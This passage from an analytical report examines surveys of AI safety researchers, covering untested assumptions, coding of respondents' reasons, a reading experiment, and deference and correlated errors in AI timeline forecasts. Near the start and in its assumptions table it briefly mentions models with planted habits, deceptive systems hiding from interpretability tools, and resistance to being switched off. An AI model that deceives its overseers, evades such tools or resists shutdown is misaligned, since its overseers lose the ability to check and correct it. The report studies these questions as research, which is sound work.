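All these tests use habits that researchers planted. A habit that developed on its own might be harder to find. So might a habit in a model that knew about the tools and was trying to beat them, which is the case CaML asked about. One panellist expected a cat-and-mouse contest. If that is right, the answer could change whenever someone improves the tools or the models.

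### Safety research that also advances capabilities

Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, and some people worry that alignment research does this by accident. Berg and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that nobody should do alignment research that has "some probability" of also making AI more capable, and that alignment and capabilities research are "mutually exclusive goals". Respondents generally disagreed with both statements, although they expected their colleagues to see a conflict between the two kinds of research.

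Both statements are extreme, so disagreement with them isn't very informative. Nearly all useful research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities, so a ban on all such research would leave very little alignment research to do. "Mutually exclusive" is an equally strong claim. A researcher who thought that half of all alignment work did more harm than good by speeding up AI could still reject both statements.

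The answers also don't show why people disagreed. Berg and colleagues suggest that respondents think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment research could hardly speed it up. McLean's interviewees, when asked whether their preferred work might speed up AI, often accepted that it might but thought it was worth doing anyway. Ajeya Cotra compared AI developers to drivers in fog who will pass piles of gold on the way to spikes and a cliff. Clearing the fog lets them drive faster, but she would still clear it because otherwise they will hit the spikes or go over the cliff. If alignment research turns out to speed up AI a lot, people who thought it could hardly do so should change their minds, but people who share Cotra's view might not.

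All three groups disagreed with Field's statement that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time." This result is hard to treat as a third test of the same assumption because the statement combines two claims. A person who wants AI to slow down might agree with the first and reject the second, but respondents could give only one answer for both.

Thorstad raises a problem that none of these statements covers. He argues that the proposed technical fixes for shutdown resistance impose a high "safety tax", meaning the safer system performs worse. Even if the two kinds of research go well together, safety and performance could still conflict in the finished product, and a company in a close race might choose performance.

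### Which assumptions have been tested

Most of these assumptions were first made before there were AI systems that could test them. In the table below, an assumption is "inherited" if respondents could base it only on earlier arguments, and nothing observed since those arguments were made could have been clear evidence against it.

| Assumption | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will come from today's kind of model | Partly tested | Language models have kept improving and nothing has replaced them, but they haven't reached the level in McLean's question |
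| Takeover by misaligned AI is the main danger | Inherited | Incidents can show that models misbehave, but ranking takeover against war or misuse means comparing catastrophes that haven't happened |
| We can't simply switch off a misbehaving system | Partly tested | Current models usually stop when asked and companies can withdraw them; the tests leave out copies beyond the operators' control and operators who refuse |
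| Deceptive systems will be able to hide from interpretability tools | Partly tested | The tools find some planted habits and miss others; results for models that try to beat the tools may differ |
| Safety and capability research are compatible | Tested in its weak form, inherited in its strong form | Companies such as Anthropic do both, so the goals aren't mutually exclusive; the surveys offer no measure of how much safety research speeds up AI, or whether the safety gained is worth it |

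An inherited assumption may still be correct, but agreement among respondents is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because many of them may have learned the same argument from the same few people. Nine of McLean's 17 interviewees thought the field relied too heavily on certain theoretical arguments, mainly those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom.

Answers about the partly tested assumptions go out of date fastest. McLean's interviewees judged the prospects of language models between March 2023 and February 2024, and most of the evidence on that question has appeared since. A new survey could ask the same people again to find out whether the evidence changed their views. A repeat survey about takeover would be harder to interpret, because a change in the answers might reflect new evidence, a new argument or only a change in what the field was talking about.

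## Sorting the reasons respondents give

To work out why answers change from one survey to the next, readers need to know why respondents held their beliefs, but most of these surveys included no question about reasons.

| Study | What respondents could say about their reasons |
|---|---|
| Scenarios survey | Nothing about why; a confidence rating, and comments describing the "other scenarios" they had in mind |
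| Two-question survey | Anything they liked, in an optional comment box |
| Timelines deference survey | The names of the people they defer to |
| McLean interviews | Reasons, in conversation, with follow-up questions |
| AE Studio survey | Three optional written answers, one of them about what alignment research neglects and why |
| Field survey | Agreement with nine ready-made statements; optional written answers about misconceptions and about a text they had read |
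| Summit survey | Written comments, some of which the organisers published |
| CaML polls | An optional explanation with each vote |

Most respondents to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, but the survey did not ask why, so its organisers could only guess.

Field did offer respondents reasons, but he chose them in advance. He had a language model extract the main objections from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with machine-learning researchers, then turned the top nine into statements to agree or disagree with. Gates had heard many other objections. *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (Gates, 2022) describes some interviewees who thought AGI was impossible because human biology or creativity is special, and others who thought it would need a robot body or would have to wait until scientists fully understood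 the brain. A respondent with one of these reasons could disagree with the statement "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI", but their answer wouldn't show why.

AE Studio used a language model to summarise the free-text answers, both because there was so much text and because the company had strong opinions of its own on the questions. It then drew four takeaways from the summary. One is that respondents see the community as small, insular and too much under the influence of a few thought leaders. Another mentions "numerous" calls to involve other disciplines. AE Studio doesn't say how many respondents made either point, but it published the anonymised answers, so a reader could count them.

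CaML invited forum readers to explain every vote, but they left only a little over 100 comments for 1,444 votes, or about one for every 14. Few people explained their vote on the statement with the highest agreement, that compassion should be among the characteristics that alignment promotes. If people tend to explain themselves only when they expect an argument, the comments will reveal little about the beliefs that nearly everyone shares.

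### A coding scheme for written comments

Two of the surveys published enough comments to sort. The scheme below has six classes.

| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment or observation | Points to a particular result, event or measurement | Alex Turner told McLean that language models usually do what he had in mind after a few words of instruction |
| Argument from premises | Gives a claim about the world and uses it to support the answer | People who build AGI might not do what the safety research recommends |
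| Analogy or history | Supports the answer with a similar case or a past one | David Krueger told McLean that decades of scientific consensus on climate change had not produced effective joint action |
| Named person or group opinion | Gives someone else's belief as a ground | Geoffrey Hinton lowered an estimate to allow for the opinions of people he knew |
| Intuition | States a belief and offers nothing behind it | Information security, biosecurity and nuclear security "seem like the paths to avoiding takeover risk" |
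| Remark on the question | Says how the person read the question, or objects to its wording or options | Much depends on whether what deployers "wanted" means their present values or their values after reflection |

A comment can belong to several classes, but "intuition" applies only when no other class does. A comment that only applies a scenario as the survey described it does not count as a remark on the question.

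The post *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* contains 19 comments, and the summit organisers printed 17 across their four groups of questions.

| Class | Two-question survey (19) | Summit survey (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment or observation | 0 | 0 |
| Argument from premises | 10 | 10 |
| Analogy or history | 0 | 0 |
| Named person or group opinion | 0 | 0 |
| Intuition | 1 | 2 |
| Remark on the question | 11 | 10 |

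The columns add up to more than 19 and 17 because three comments in the first survey and five in the second contain both an argument and a remark on the question. The scheme and the counts are new to this report, and no second coder has checked the results.

Some of the comments could have been coded differently. One summit attendee wrote that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI labs. That counts above as a premise in an argument about where money should go, but another coder might call it an observation. One of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that a nearly ideal future might require advanced AI, which is a claim about the world, but they used it to show what the question covered. RAi UK acknowledges that coding its much larger set of answers involved the same kind of subjective judgement. Recoding a few comments would change the totals slightly but not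 the pattern. Nearly all of the 36 comments are remarks on the question or short arguments, and none clearly cites an experiment or gives another person's opinion as a reason.

Respondents who named no sources may still have drawn on other people's ideas. One of Bensinger's respondents listed "production web", the name of a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, among the possible disasters. Another wrote of "empty optimizers producing paperclips", an image that Nick Bostrom made famous. Neither respondent named the source, and perhaps neither thought of it as a source.

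### What the arguments were for

The ten arguments in Bensinger's survey are less informative than they look, because nine of them explain why the respondent's two answers differ or why they are close together. The first question was about too little technical safety research, and the second was about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. For example, someone who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap: whoever builds the AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, safe systems might always be less capable and lose out to competitors, and alignment might be impossible. Another respondent, who answered 20% and 90%, wrote that technical research was necessary but that much else was needed too, which explains why the first number is so much lower than the second but not why the second is 90%.

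The exception came from a respondent who answered 50% to both questions and described a scenario in which AI becomes able to imitate smart humans cheaply, governments use it to copy researchers in large numbers, and science speeds up enormously. The respondent thought individuals could do great harm in the period when AI was already powerful but the new technology hadn't yet ended scarcity. They also worried about later dangers, such as a happiness drug that everybody ends up taking.

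Three summit attendees also gave reasons for how large they thought the risk was. One expected competition between companies and countries to lead to superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would keep control of it. Another thought that handing over control would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used. The third expected most of the danger to come from the indirect effects of technology. So four of the 36 comments give a reason why a researcher thinks a catastrophe is likely or unlikely.

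The design of the forms probably accounts for much of this. Bensinger labelled the box "Comments / questions / objections to the framing / etc.", which invited people to object to the framing. He also put two similar questions next to each other, which encouraged people to explain the difference. Respondents might have written different comments if the box had been labelled "What is your main reason for this number?"

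Selection also affects which reasons appear in the comments. Bensinger grouped the comments in a way he called arbitrary and cut remarks about uncertainty, although a large number of respondents had said that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable. Nine of the 19 comments have a mark showing that he removed something. The count for intuition is therefore nearly worthless, since he would probably have cut a sentence like "this is only a gut feeling". People with high estimates also commented more. Thirteen of the 19 comments came from respondents whose higher answer was at least 50%, although at least half of all respondents put the risk from misalignment at 30% or less. Bensinger noticed this tendency but didn't know the reason for it.

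The 36 comments are far from a random sample, because the summit organisers chose the ones they considered notable. "I mostly trust my colleague's number" might be a common reason at such a meeting without seeming notable to anyone. If the comments were a random sample of everything respondents could have written, finding none that cite an experiment would suggest that fewer than about 8% of such comments do. That estimate doesn't apply here, and the zeros describe only what the organisers published.

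### Reasons people gave in conversation

Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* gave kinds of reasons that didn't appear in the comment boxes. At least six of the 17 supported a point with an analogy or a historical example. Adam Gleave argued that a thousand copies of a system no smarter than he is could be dangerous, and pointed out that the team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably had no more than 100 people. Gillian Hadfield compared a loss of trust in institutions that rely on AI to a bank run. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected deep learning to lead to human-level AI because it had produced all the breakthroughs since 2010.

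Field's survey contains a smaller example of the same effect. He asked what respondents found implausible in a text they had just read, and published four of the answers. Two of them use an analogy with Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip. One respondent argued that extending the trend far enough leads to a prediction of impossibly small transistors. People evidently do reason from past cases when a question allows it, so the format of the other two surveys may be the main reason they contain no analogies.

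Interviews can also miss some reasons. McLean asked interviewees for their inside views, which would have discouraged them from citing a colleague's opinion even if it was one of their reasons.

McLean also asked about the field's mistakes, and the most common complaint was the one mentioned above, that the case for AI risk relies too heavily on theoretical arguments. Of the nine interviewees who made it, Turner gave the most detailed version. He objected to the trust people place in loose analogies and to their failure to look for ways of testing the theories. He also thought they underestimated how easily a long argument can fail. An argument with ten steps, each 90% likely to be right if the earlier ones are, has only about a 35% chance of being right throughout. (Its conclusion could still be true, since there may be another way to reach it.)

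One of Turner's examples was Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for aligning AGI because it trains a system to maximise its reward, which would lead the system to take control of the reward signal. Turner accepted that some systems might turn out this way, but said that this didn't follow from the nature of reinforcement learning and would have to be checked empirically.

Jamie Bernardi had a related complaint. The early arguments described AGI as an agent that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles, while today's systems get most of their ability from enormous amounts of data. Bernardi suggested that if such a system seeks power, it may have learned to do so from humans. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the argument that survival and power help with almost any goal. Two researchers could therefore agree that advanced AI will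 seek power, one for each reason. They should expect different results from an experiment that removed examples of power-seeking from the training data, but a survey that recorded only their agreement would not show this difference.

Four interviewees complained that the field's research was too theoretical, and two of them singled out MIRI's work on idealised agents. Evan Hubinger replied that when MIRI did much of that work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. He added that the best work now is all empirical.

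This is a good defence of what MIRI did at the time. It is less help to someone who still believes the risk is high because of the same arguments, since experiments can now test some of the premises. Gleave agreed with the general complaint but warned against overcorrecting. He thinks the safety community is valuable partly because it notices problems before the evidence is obvious.

The nine complaints were criticisms of the field, made in answer to a question that asked for criticism. They don't show that the respondents thought their own beliefs rested on shaky theory.

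### An experiment with four readings

If people's beliefs about AI risk depend on arguments, a new argument should sometimes change them. Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Respondents rated the nine statements, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. The survey software assigned each person at random to one of four passages:

- an excerpt from "Myths and Moonshine", in which Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarises the worries about alignment
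- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about technological risk, which concentrates on technologies other than AI
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of what AI might do in the near future
- a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the control

Of the 111 respondents, 87 got past the reading to the last part of the survey. After the reading, they agreed slightly less that people overstate catastrophic risks and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, but neither change was statistically significant. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four.

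Field takes the result as support for the idea that AI experts have robust and coherent worldviews, and suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to update. That may be so, but the experiment was too small to show it. It had 87 people and four passages, so about 22 people read each passage. Before the reading, ratings of the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the standard deviation of the changes would be about 0.76 points (1.2 × √0.4), and the difference in average change between one passage and the control would have a standard error of about 0.23 points.

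On these assumptions, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a passage's effect only if the true effect was at least about 0.64 points. Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on this statement, so five minutes of reading would have had to move people by more than a third of the gap between the two groups. Even if Russell's excerpt had moved a third of its readers by a full point, an impressive result for a short text, the comparison with the control would have detected it only about 30% of the time.

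Combining all 87 readers makes the test more sensitive. It would usually have detected an average change of about a quarter of a point between the first and second ratings, so the experiment is decent evidence that the readings didn't cause a large shift across the whole group. But the combined figure includes the people who read the control article, so it can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of answering the same questions twice. People may also repeat their first rating because they remember it and want to seem consistent.

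If some of the 24 people who dropped out did so because a passage annoyed them, the remaining readers were friendlier to the arguments than the original group. We can also learn almost nothing about alignment researchers in particular from the experiment, because probably only seven safety researchers finished, about two per passage, and most of them already gave answers close to the worried end of the scale.

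A longer conversation may have more effect. Gates's interviews usually lasted 40 to 60 minutes and often turned into a debate. Five to six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no control group, and people can't always tell whether or why they have changed their minds. Still, the contrast is a reason not to conclude from Field's result that arguments make no difference.

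### Knowing the term and holding the belief

Field also asked how familiar people were with ideas from AI safety. They could answer that they had never heard of an idea, had heard of it, knew a little, knew a fair amount or knew it well. For instrumental convergence, 21% of experts chose one of the last two answers. His abstract wrongly reports that only 21% had "heard of" it.

According to Field's table, 63% of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is higher if any of the 63% had too. The paper's discussion also understates how many had heard of coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. It gives the share as 8%, but the table implies at least 23%. Someone quoting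 the instrumental convergence result could say that about a fifth of Field's respondents knew the idea fairly well.

The correct figures still show that many machine-learning experts don't know the vocabulary. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. In support, he reports that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

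The influence could just as well run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. They are also more likely to join a fellowship like the one that supplied most of Field's safety researchers. Giving the arguments to people unfamiliar with them and measuring whether their views change would help settle this, but Field's experiment was too small to do so.

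Knowing a term is also different from holding the belief it stands for. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some who agreed without knowing the term well may have worked out the argument themselves, learned it without the name, or got the idea from a film, and the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons.

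### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

Even if a survey asked everyone for their reasons, respondents might not know what caused their beliefs. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

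Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only read about a situation often guessed the same causes that the participants reported. They concluded that participants, like the outsiders, were often picking a plausible cause from their general knowledge of why people do things, rather than looking inward and finding the cause.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the test was unfair. Each shopper saw one arrangement of stockings, but no one can see the effect of position without comparing many shoppers' choices. They thought psychologists should ask *when* people can report the causes of their judgements, since people surely can sometimes but not always.

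A later reply, *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), bears more directly on the choice between questionnaires and interviews. It builds on a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and many explained a choice they had never made. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment for the 2013 paper, but had a trained interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Those participants noticed the switch in 80% of cases.

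So careful interviewing can improve people's reports, at least about a choice they made a few minutes earlier. It is much less clear that an interviewer could help researchers recall how they formed their opinions of AI risk, which may have developed over ten years of reading and conversation.

Different classes of comment in these surveys deserve different amounts of trust. One respondent wrote that AGI developers might ignore safety research. Most people in the field could have given that reason if asked, whatever had led them to their own number, so it is weak evidence of how the respondent arrived at 12%. It is still a sensible argument, and readers can judge it on its merits without knowing whether it influenced the estimate.

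Respondents' remarks about the question are more reliable than their explanations of why they hold a belief. A person who says that their answer would be 38% on a literal reading is answering a second question, which doesn't require knowing the hidden causes of a belief. Such remarks can also reveal mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice. In the discussion of the poll that Brazilek and colleagues posted in July 2026, one voter reported changing an answer "quite a lot" because another comment showed that they had misunderstood the statement. The voter hoped that written justifications would show how other people had read it.

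The technical arguments that researchers give one another are the hardest reasons to interpret, because someone who repeats them may be deferring to the expert who made them. When a commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggested that listeners use such arguments as an excuse to believe the expert, Sam Clarke replied that he had done this "loads" himself. If he had filled in a survey's comment box on one of those occasions, he would presumably have given the technical reasons, and a coder would have counted them as an argument from premises.

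## Testing for deference that respondents do not report

Respondents may defer to others without saying so in their written reasons, so a survey has to ask about deference directly. In October 2022, at Daniel Kokotajlo's suggestion, Sam Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the EA Forum to list, in order, the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could also answer "inside view", meaning that they followed their own independent impression. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 people.

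| How often respondents named them | Sources |
|---|---|
| Most often, each at least twice as often as any source below | "Inside view"; Ajeya Cotra |
| Next, each roughly twice as often as any source below, or more | Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky |
| Less often | Everyone else, including the forecasting site Metaculus and AI Impacts' surveys |

These ratios imply that respondents named Cotra at least about four times as often as anyone outside the top and middle groups. She had written a long forecast for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. The forecast, known as "bio anchors", uses the brain's computing power to help estimate how much computation advanced AI would need.

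A simple tally counts a respondent's first and third choices equally, so Clarke also gave each source three points for every respondent who ranked it first, two for second and one for third. This changed the order of the sources slightly, but the groups in the table stayed the same.

Clarke then combined sources whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments into clusters. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the bio anchors forecast, another contained Yudkowsky and MIRI, and a third contained only Kokotajlo. Three of the five people respondents named most often were therefore in the same cluster. A respondent who named all three would appear to have three sources, but might be relying on one line of argument.

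Even the separate clusters may overlap. A forum commenter remembered a 2022 talk in which Kokotajlo argued for timelines of about ten years and said he was standing on Cotra's shoulders. If he used her framework with different numbers, a flaw in it would have affected the people who deferred to him as well as those who deferred to her. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to people in the main clusters. If so, there was more deference than the answers showed.

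### How far to trust "inside view"

Anyone on the forums could answer, so the survey shows whom some forum users followed in 2022 rather than alignment researchers' habits. Other people may follow other sources. One commenter pointed out that the research group Epoch had given more weight than these respondents did to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, and less to Cotra.

Clarke asked respondents only to name the sources they deferred to, so when a reader asked why they deferred to them, he had no answers to report. Respondents may have chosen Cotra because her forecast was the most thorough one available, or because everyone they knew had chosen her. They also had no way to indicate how much weight they gave each source. One person who ranked "inside view" first and Cotra second might have relied on Cotra for a tenth of their estimate, and another for nearly half.

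Clarke had expected fewer people to answer "inside view". He suggested that people with inside views might have been keener to respond because it's cool to have one. A commenter agreed, and thought anonymity wouldn't fully solve the problem because people may not like admitting, even to themselves, that they have no inside view. They suggested reading the results as answers to "Who do people claim to defer to?"

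One respondent later had doubts of this kind. They couldn't remember whether they had written "inside view", but thought they might have. They wrote that their view at the time really consisted of confusion, disagreements with other people's forecasting methods, and intuitions picked up largely from the people around them. They named two of the forecasts that had influenced them, Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five to seven years. They would have given both less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

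That is only one person, and nobody knows how many others would say the same. Some respondents may also have overstated their deference. Clarke notes that respondents had to decide for themselves how much checking turns a borrowed belief into an independent impression. A modest person who had worked through Cotra's whole forecast might still have written "Cotra". But since people seem to admire inside views, the survey probably understates deference overall.

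### What researchers say about one another

Four of McLean's 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought many people in the field don't think enough for themselves. Some of the four said people were too willing to adopt the views of a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Nick Bostrom. Alex Turner called it "hero worship". Jamie Bernardi thought this deference was especially worrying now that the safety community has a major voice in AI policy, because the judgement of a handful of people could affect governments. Daniel Filan had noticed newcomers looking for the community-approved way of doing things. Ole Jorgensen thought lots of people were probably deferring without realising it.

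If Jorgensen is right, asking people whom they defer to will miss much of their deference. But all four were describing other people, and it is easier to notice that a colleague repeats Yudkowsky's arguments than to know whether the colleague has checked them.

A language model's summary of AE Studio's written answers also includes the complaint about a few thought leaders, along with worries that the field lacks objective measures of research impact and ways to correct itself. These problems could be connected, since newcomers who can't judge work by its results have little besides reputation to judge it by. The two sets of complaints don't count as independent confirmation, because AE Studio's respondents may have read or heard the same criticism as McLean's interviewees, and the opinion that people in the field defer too much can itself spread through deference.

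### What respondents think their colleagues believe

AE Studio's survey also measured second-order beliefs, or respondents' predictions of what their colleagues believe. Respondents rated statements such as "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment", and later rated versions about what the alignment research community as a whole believes. Berg and colleagues compared the two sets of answers.

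| Subject | Respondents' own views | What they expected of the community |
|---|---|---|
| Which research directions are promising | Evaluations and interpretability first, theory last | Nearly the same order |
| AGI within five years of the 2024 survey | Most didn't expect it | Would generally expect it |
| Safety and capabilities research | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Fairly optimistic | Less optimistic |
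| High intelligence as the quality that makes someone most effective | One quality among several | About 2.5 times as much emphasis on it |
| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favour | Lukewarm |

Respondents may have predicted the ranking of research directions so well because job advertisements, papers and grants show which directions are popular. Beliefs about timelines are harder to observe, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to talk about it than people who don't, so a researcher who judged by conversation would overestimate how common short timelines are.

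Berg and colleagues describe these mistakes as a false consensus effect, which usually means overestimating how many people share one's own view. The averages on AGI show nearly the opposite, since respondents expected their colleagues to disagree with them. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Both effects could occur together if the people who expected AGI soon were the most likely to think everyone else did. Someone could check this with the published data.

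The predictions may also have been more accurate than they look. Berg and colleagues compared them with the views of their respondents, but the question was about the whole community. If senior researchers at the big companies expected AGI sooner and mostly didn't take the survey, a prediction that didn't match the sample could still have been right about the community. Some respondents may also have taken "the community as a whole" to mean its best-known members.

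If researchers defer to their colleagues but misjudge what those colleagues believe, their own beliefs can shift toward the mistaken view. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 put the chance of AGI within five years at 70% and say so often. The other 80 privately think the chance is 20%, so the average is 30%. Because those 80 mostly hear from the 20, each concludes that a typical colleague would say 70%. If they give this supposed consensus two thirds of the weight and their own view one third, their estimates rise to about 53% and the field's average rises to about 57%. All 100 researchers now think AGI within five years is more likely than not, although only 20 reached that conclusion from their own model and nobody has learned anything new about AI.

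AE Studio's results don't show that this happened. If respondents had fully adopted the consensus they imagined, their own views would have matched their predictions of their colleagues' views. They may have moved part of the way, like the 80 researchers in the example, who still end up below 70%, or they may have ignored their colleagues. To tell which, we would need to know what the same people believed before they formed an impression of their colleagues' views, but AE Studio surveyed them only once.

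### How many independent opinions a survey contains

Deference matters a great deal to someone who wants to treat the average answer as evidence about AI. Suppose *n* people estimate the year AGI will arrive, and each person's error is the difference between their estimate and the true year. Assume that the estimates don't tend to be too early or too late, that each error has the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between two people's errors is *r*. The value of *r* is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

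When the errors are added up, each person contributes σ² to the variance of the total, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of people contributes *r*σ². Dividing the total by *n* to get the average error divides its variance by *n*²:

variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

For *m* people with unrelated errors, the variance of the average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate:

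*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that the upper limits on precision tend to be remarkably low. The table gives the formula's results for CaML's panel, the summit survey and the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count of the whole field.

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
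|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 59 | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,100 | 1,100 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At *r* = 0.3, surveying the whole field would be hardly more informative than surveying the 59 people at the summit, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, write that one more correlated expert usually adds very little information. Here, a sixtieth respondent would add about 0.002 of an independent opinion.

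If a typical person's error is five years, the average of 59 independent estimates would typically be off by about eight months. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.3, the average would be off by nearly three years. Nobody could detect this from the spread of the answers, because an error that everybody shares shifts every answer by the same amount.

Copying can produce such a correlation. Suppose the 59 people copied their answers from ten independent forecasters, each with an equal number of followers. The survey would then contain ten independent opinions, and *r* would be about 0.08. This example quantifies Clarke's suspicion about the same ten or so people. Unequal influence would reduce the number of independent opinions further. If one forecaster supplied 30 of the 59 answers and the other nine shared the rest equally, the survey would be worth only 3.5 independent opinions.

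Unreported deference does not make a survey less useful for learning what researchers believe. A researcher who copied a date from Cotra still believes it and may plan a career around it, so all 59 answers count for this purpose.

### Why nobody knows the correlation

To estimate *r*, someone would need to check whether the same researchers tended to be wrong in the same direction across many forecasts on questions that have since been settled. The surveys discussed here don't provide such forecasts. Estimating *r* for p(doom) is harder still, since even a catastrophe wouldn't reveal what the right probability had been.

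Studies from other fields have found strong correlations between experts' judgments. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites an experiment in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine estimated the number of advertising pages it had sold each year. The average correlation between two people's estimates was 0.60. Studies of sports forecasting, economic modelling and medicine found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97.

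These numbers can't go into the formula because they are correlations between people's answers, and the formula uses the correlation between their errors. Two excellent forecasters will give nearly the same answers because both are nearly right, so their answers could have a correlation of 0.95 even if their small remaining errors were unrelated.

Experts can also agree closely without hearing each other's opinions. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, each expert assigns weights to the same pieces of evidence and adds a random error of their own, without deferring to anyone. If two experts use the same weights, and the variance of their random errors is a quarter of the variance that comes from the evidence, their answers have a correlation of 0.8. Alignment researchers read many of the same papers and often had similar training, so they might agree this closely even if none of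 them deferred to anyone.

A shared error makes the average equally wrong whether it came from deference or from shared evidence. If 59 people independently read the same misleading experiment and believe it, their average will be as wrong as if 58 of them had copied the 59th. But the source affects how soon people correct the error, because those who copied a colleague correct it later than the colleague does. Ingrid, for example, corrected hers after Tomas changed his mind.

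### The case for deferring

An interpretability researcher who spent six months building a model of AI timelines would lose six months of interpretability research, and might still have a worse estimate than a specialist's. Researchers specialise because this trade is usually a bad one. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke says that most people lack the time to form their own view of timelines, and recommends that they say whose view they are using. One of his examples of good practice is someone who simply defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question the most.

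About two years after the survey, Cotra wrote that she herself now deferred heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers like him at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and METR, which tests what AI models can do. She thought they understood the conceptual arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the most capable AI systems. This is a sensible reason to defer, and she stated it openly. But anyone who still deferred to Cotra was then partly deferring to Greenblatt, perhaps without knowing it.

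To defer well, people need some way to recognise an expert. One forum writer, arguing against deferring to professional forecasters about AI, listed four reasons to trust someone: a record of success on the same subject, selection by a field where mistakes are easy to detect, arguments that keep proving correct when checked, and much greater intelligence combined with honesty. The first two mostly don't apply to AI catastrophes, because nobody has a track record on them and most claims about them can't yet be checked. A commenter replied that if a subject is so hard that experts can't prove themselves, amateurs should also trust their own inside views less, and that averaging several partly independent opinions is probably better than relying on one.

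Deferring to a specialist can make each researcher more accurate but the survey's average less accurate. Suppose 59 researchers would typically be off by ten years if they estimated the date of AGI themselves, while Maya, a specialist, is typically off by three. If all 59 copied her, each would become more accurate, and the survey's average would also be off by about three years. Without the copying, the average would be off by about 1.3 years if their errors were unrelated, but by 5.6 years if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Whether deference makes the average worse therefore depends on how much Maya knows and how similar the researchers' errors would have been without her.

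The other problems with deference build up over time. The writer who listed the four reasons thought that when everyone keeps updating on everyone else's views, people have fewer new ideas and repeat beliefs less precisely than the people who first stated them. Clarke worries that people who talk mostly to each other will settle on similar timelines for no good reason, and that people who don't discuss how they defer never have to check whether their approach makes sense. He adds that it can be useful for groups to work from different assumptions.

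Telling everyone to rely on an inside view wouldn't remove these problems, because colleagues also influence which arguments a person hears and which objections they think to look for. The commenter who defended averaging suggested, as a compromise, that people argue from their inside view but let others' views affect what they do. Another forum user already does something like the first half of this, usually reporting probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring, so that others don't defer to second-hand opinions. Taking others' opinions into account would make this user's AGI date somewhat later, though they found it hard to fully separate their own view from other people's.

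### Observations that would separate deference from shared evidence

A single round of estimates can't show why people agree. The most useful observations come from cases where deference and shared evidence would lead to different answers.

| Situation | If people mostly defer | If people mostly share evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A leading figure changes an estimate without giving reasons | Other people's estimates follow | Other people's estimates stay put |
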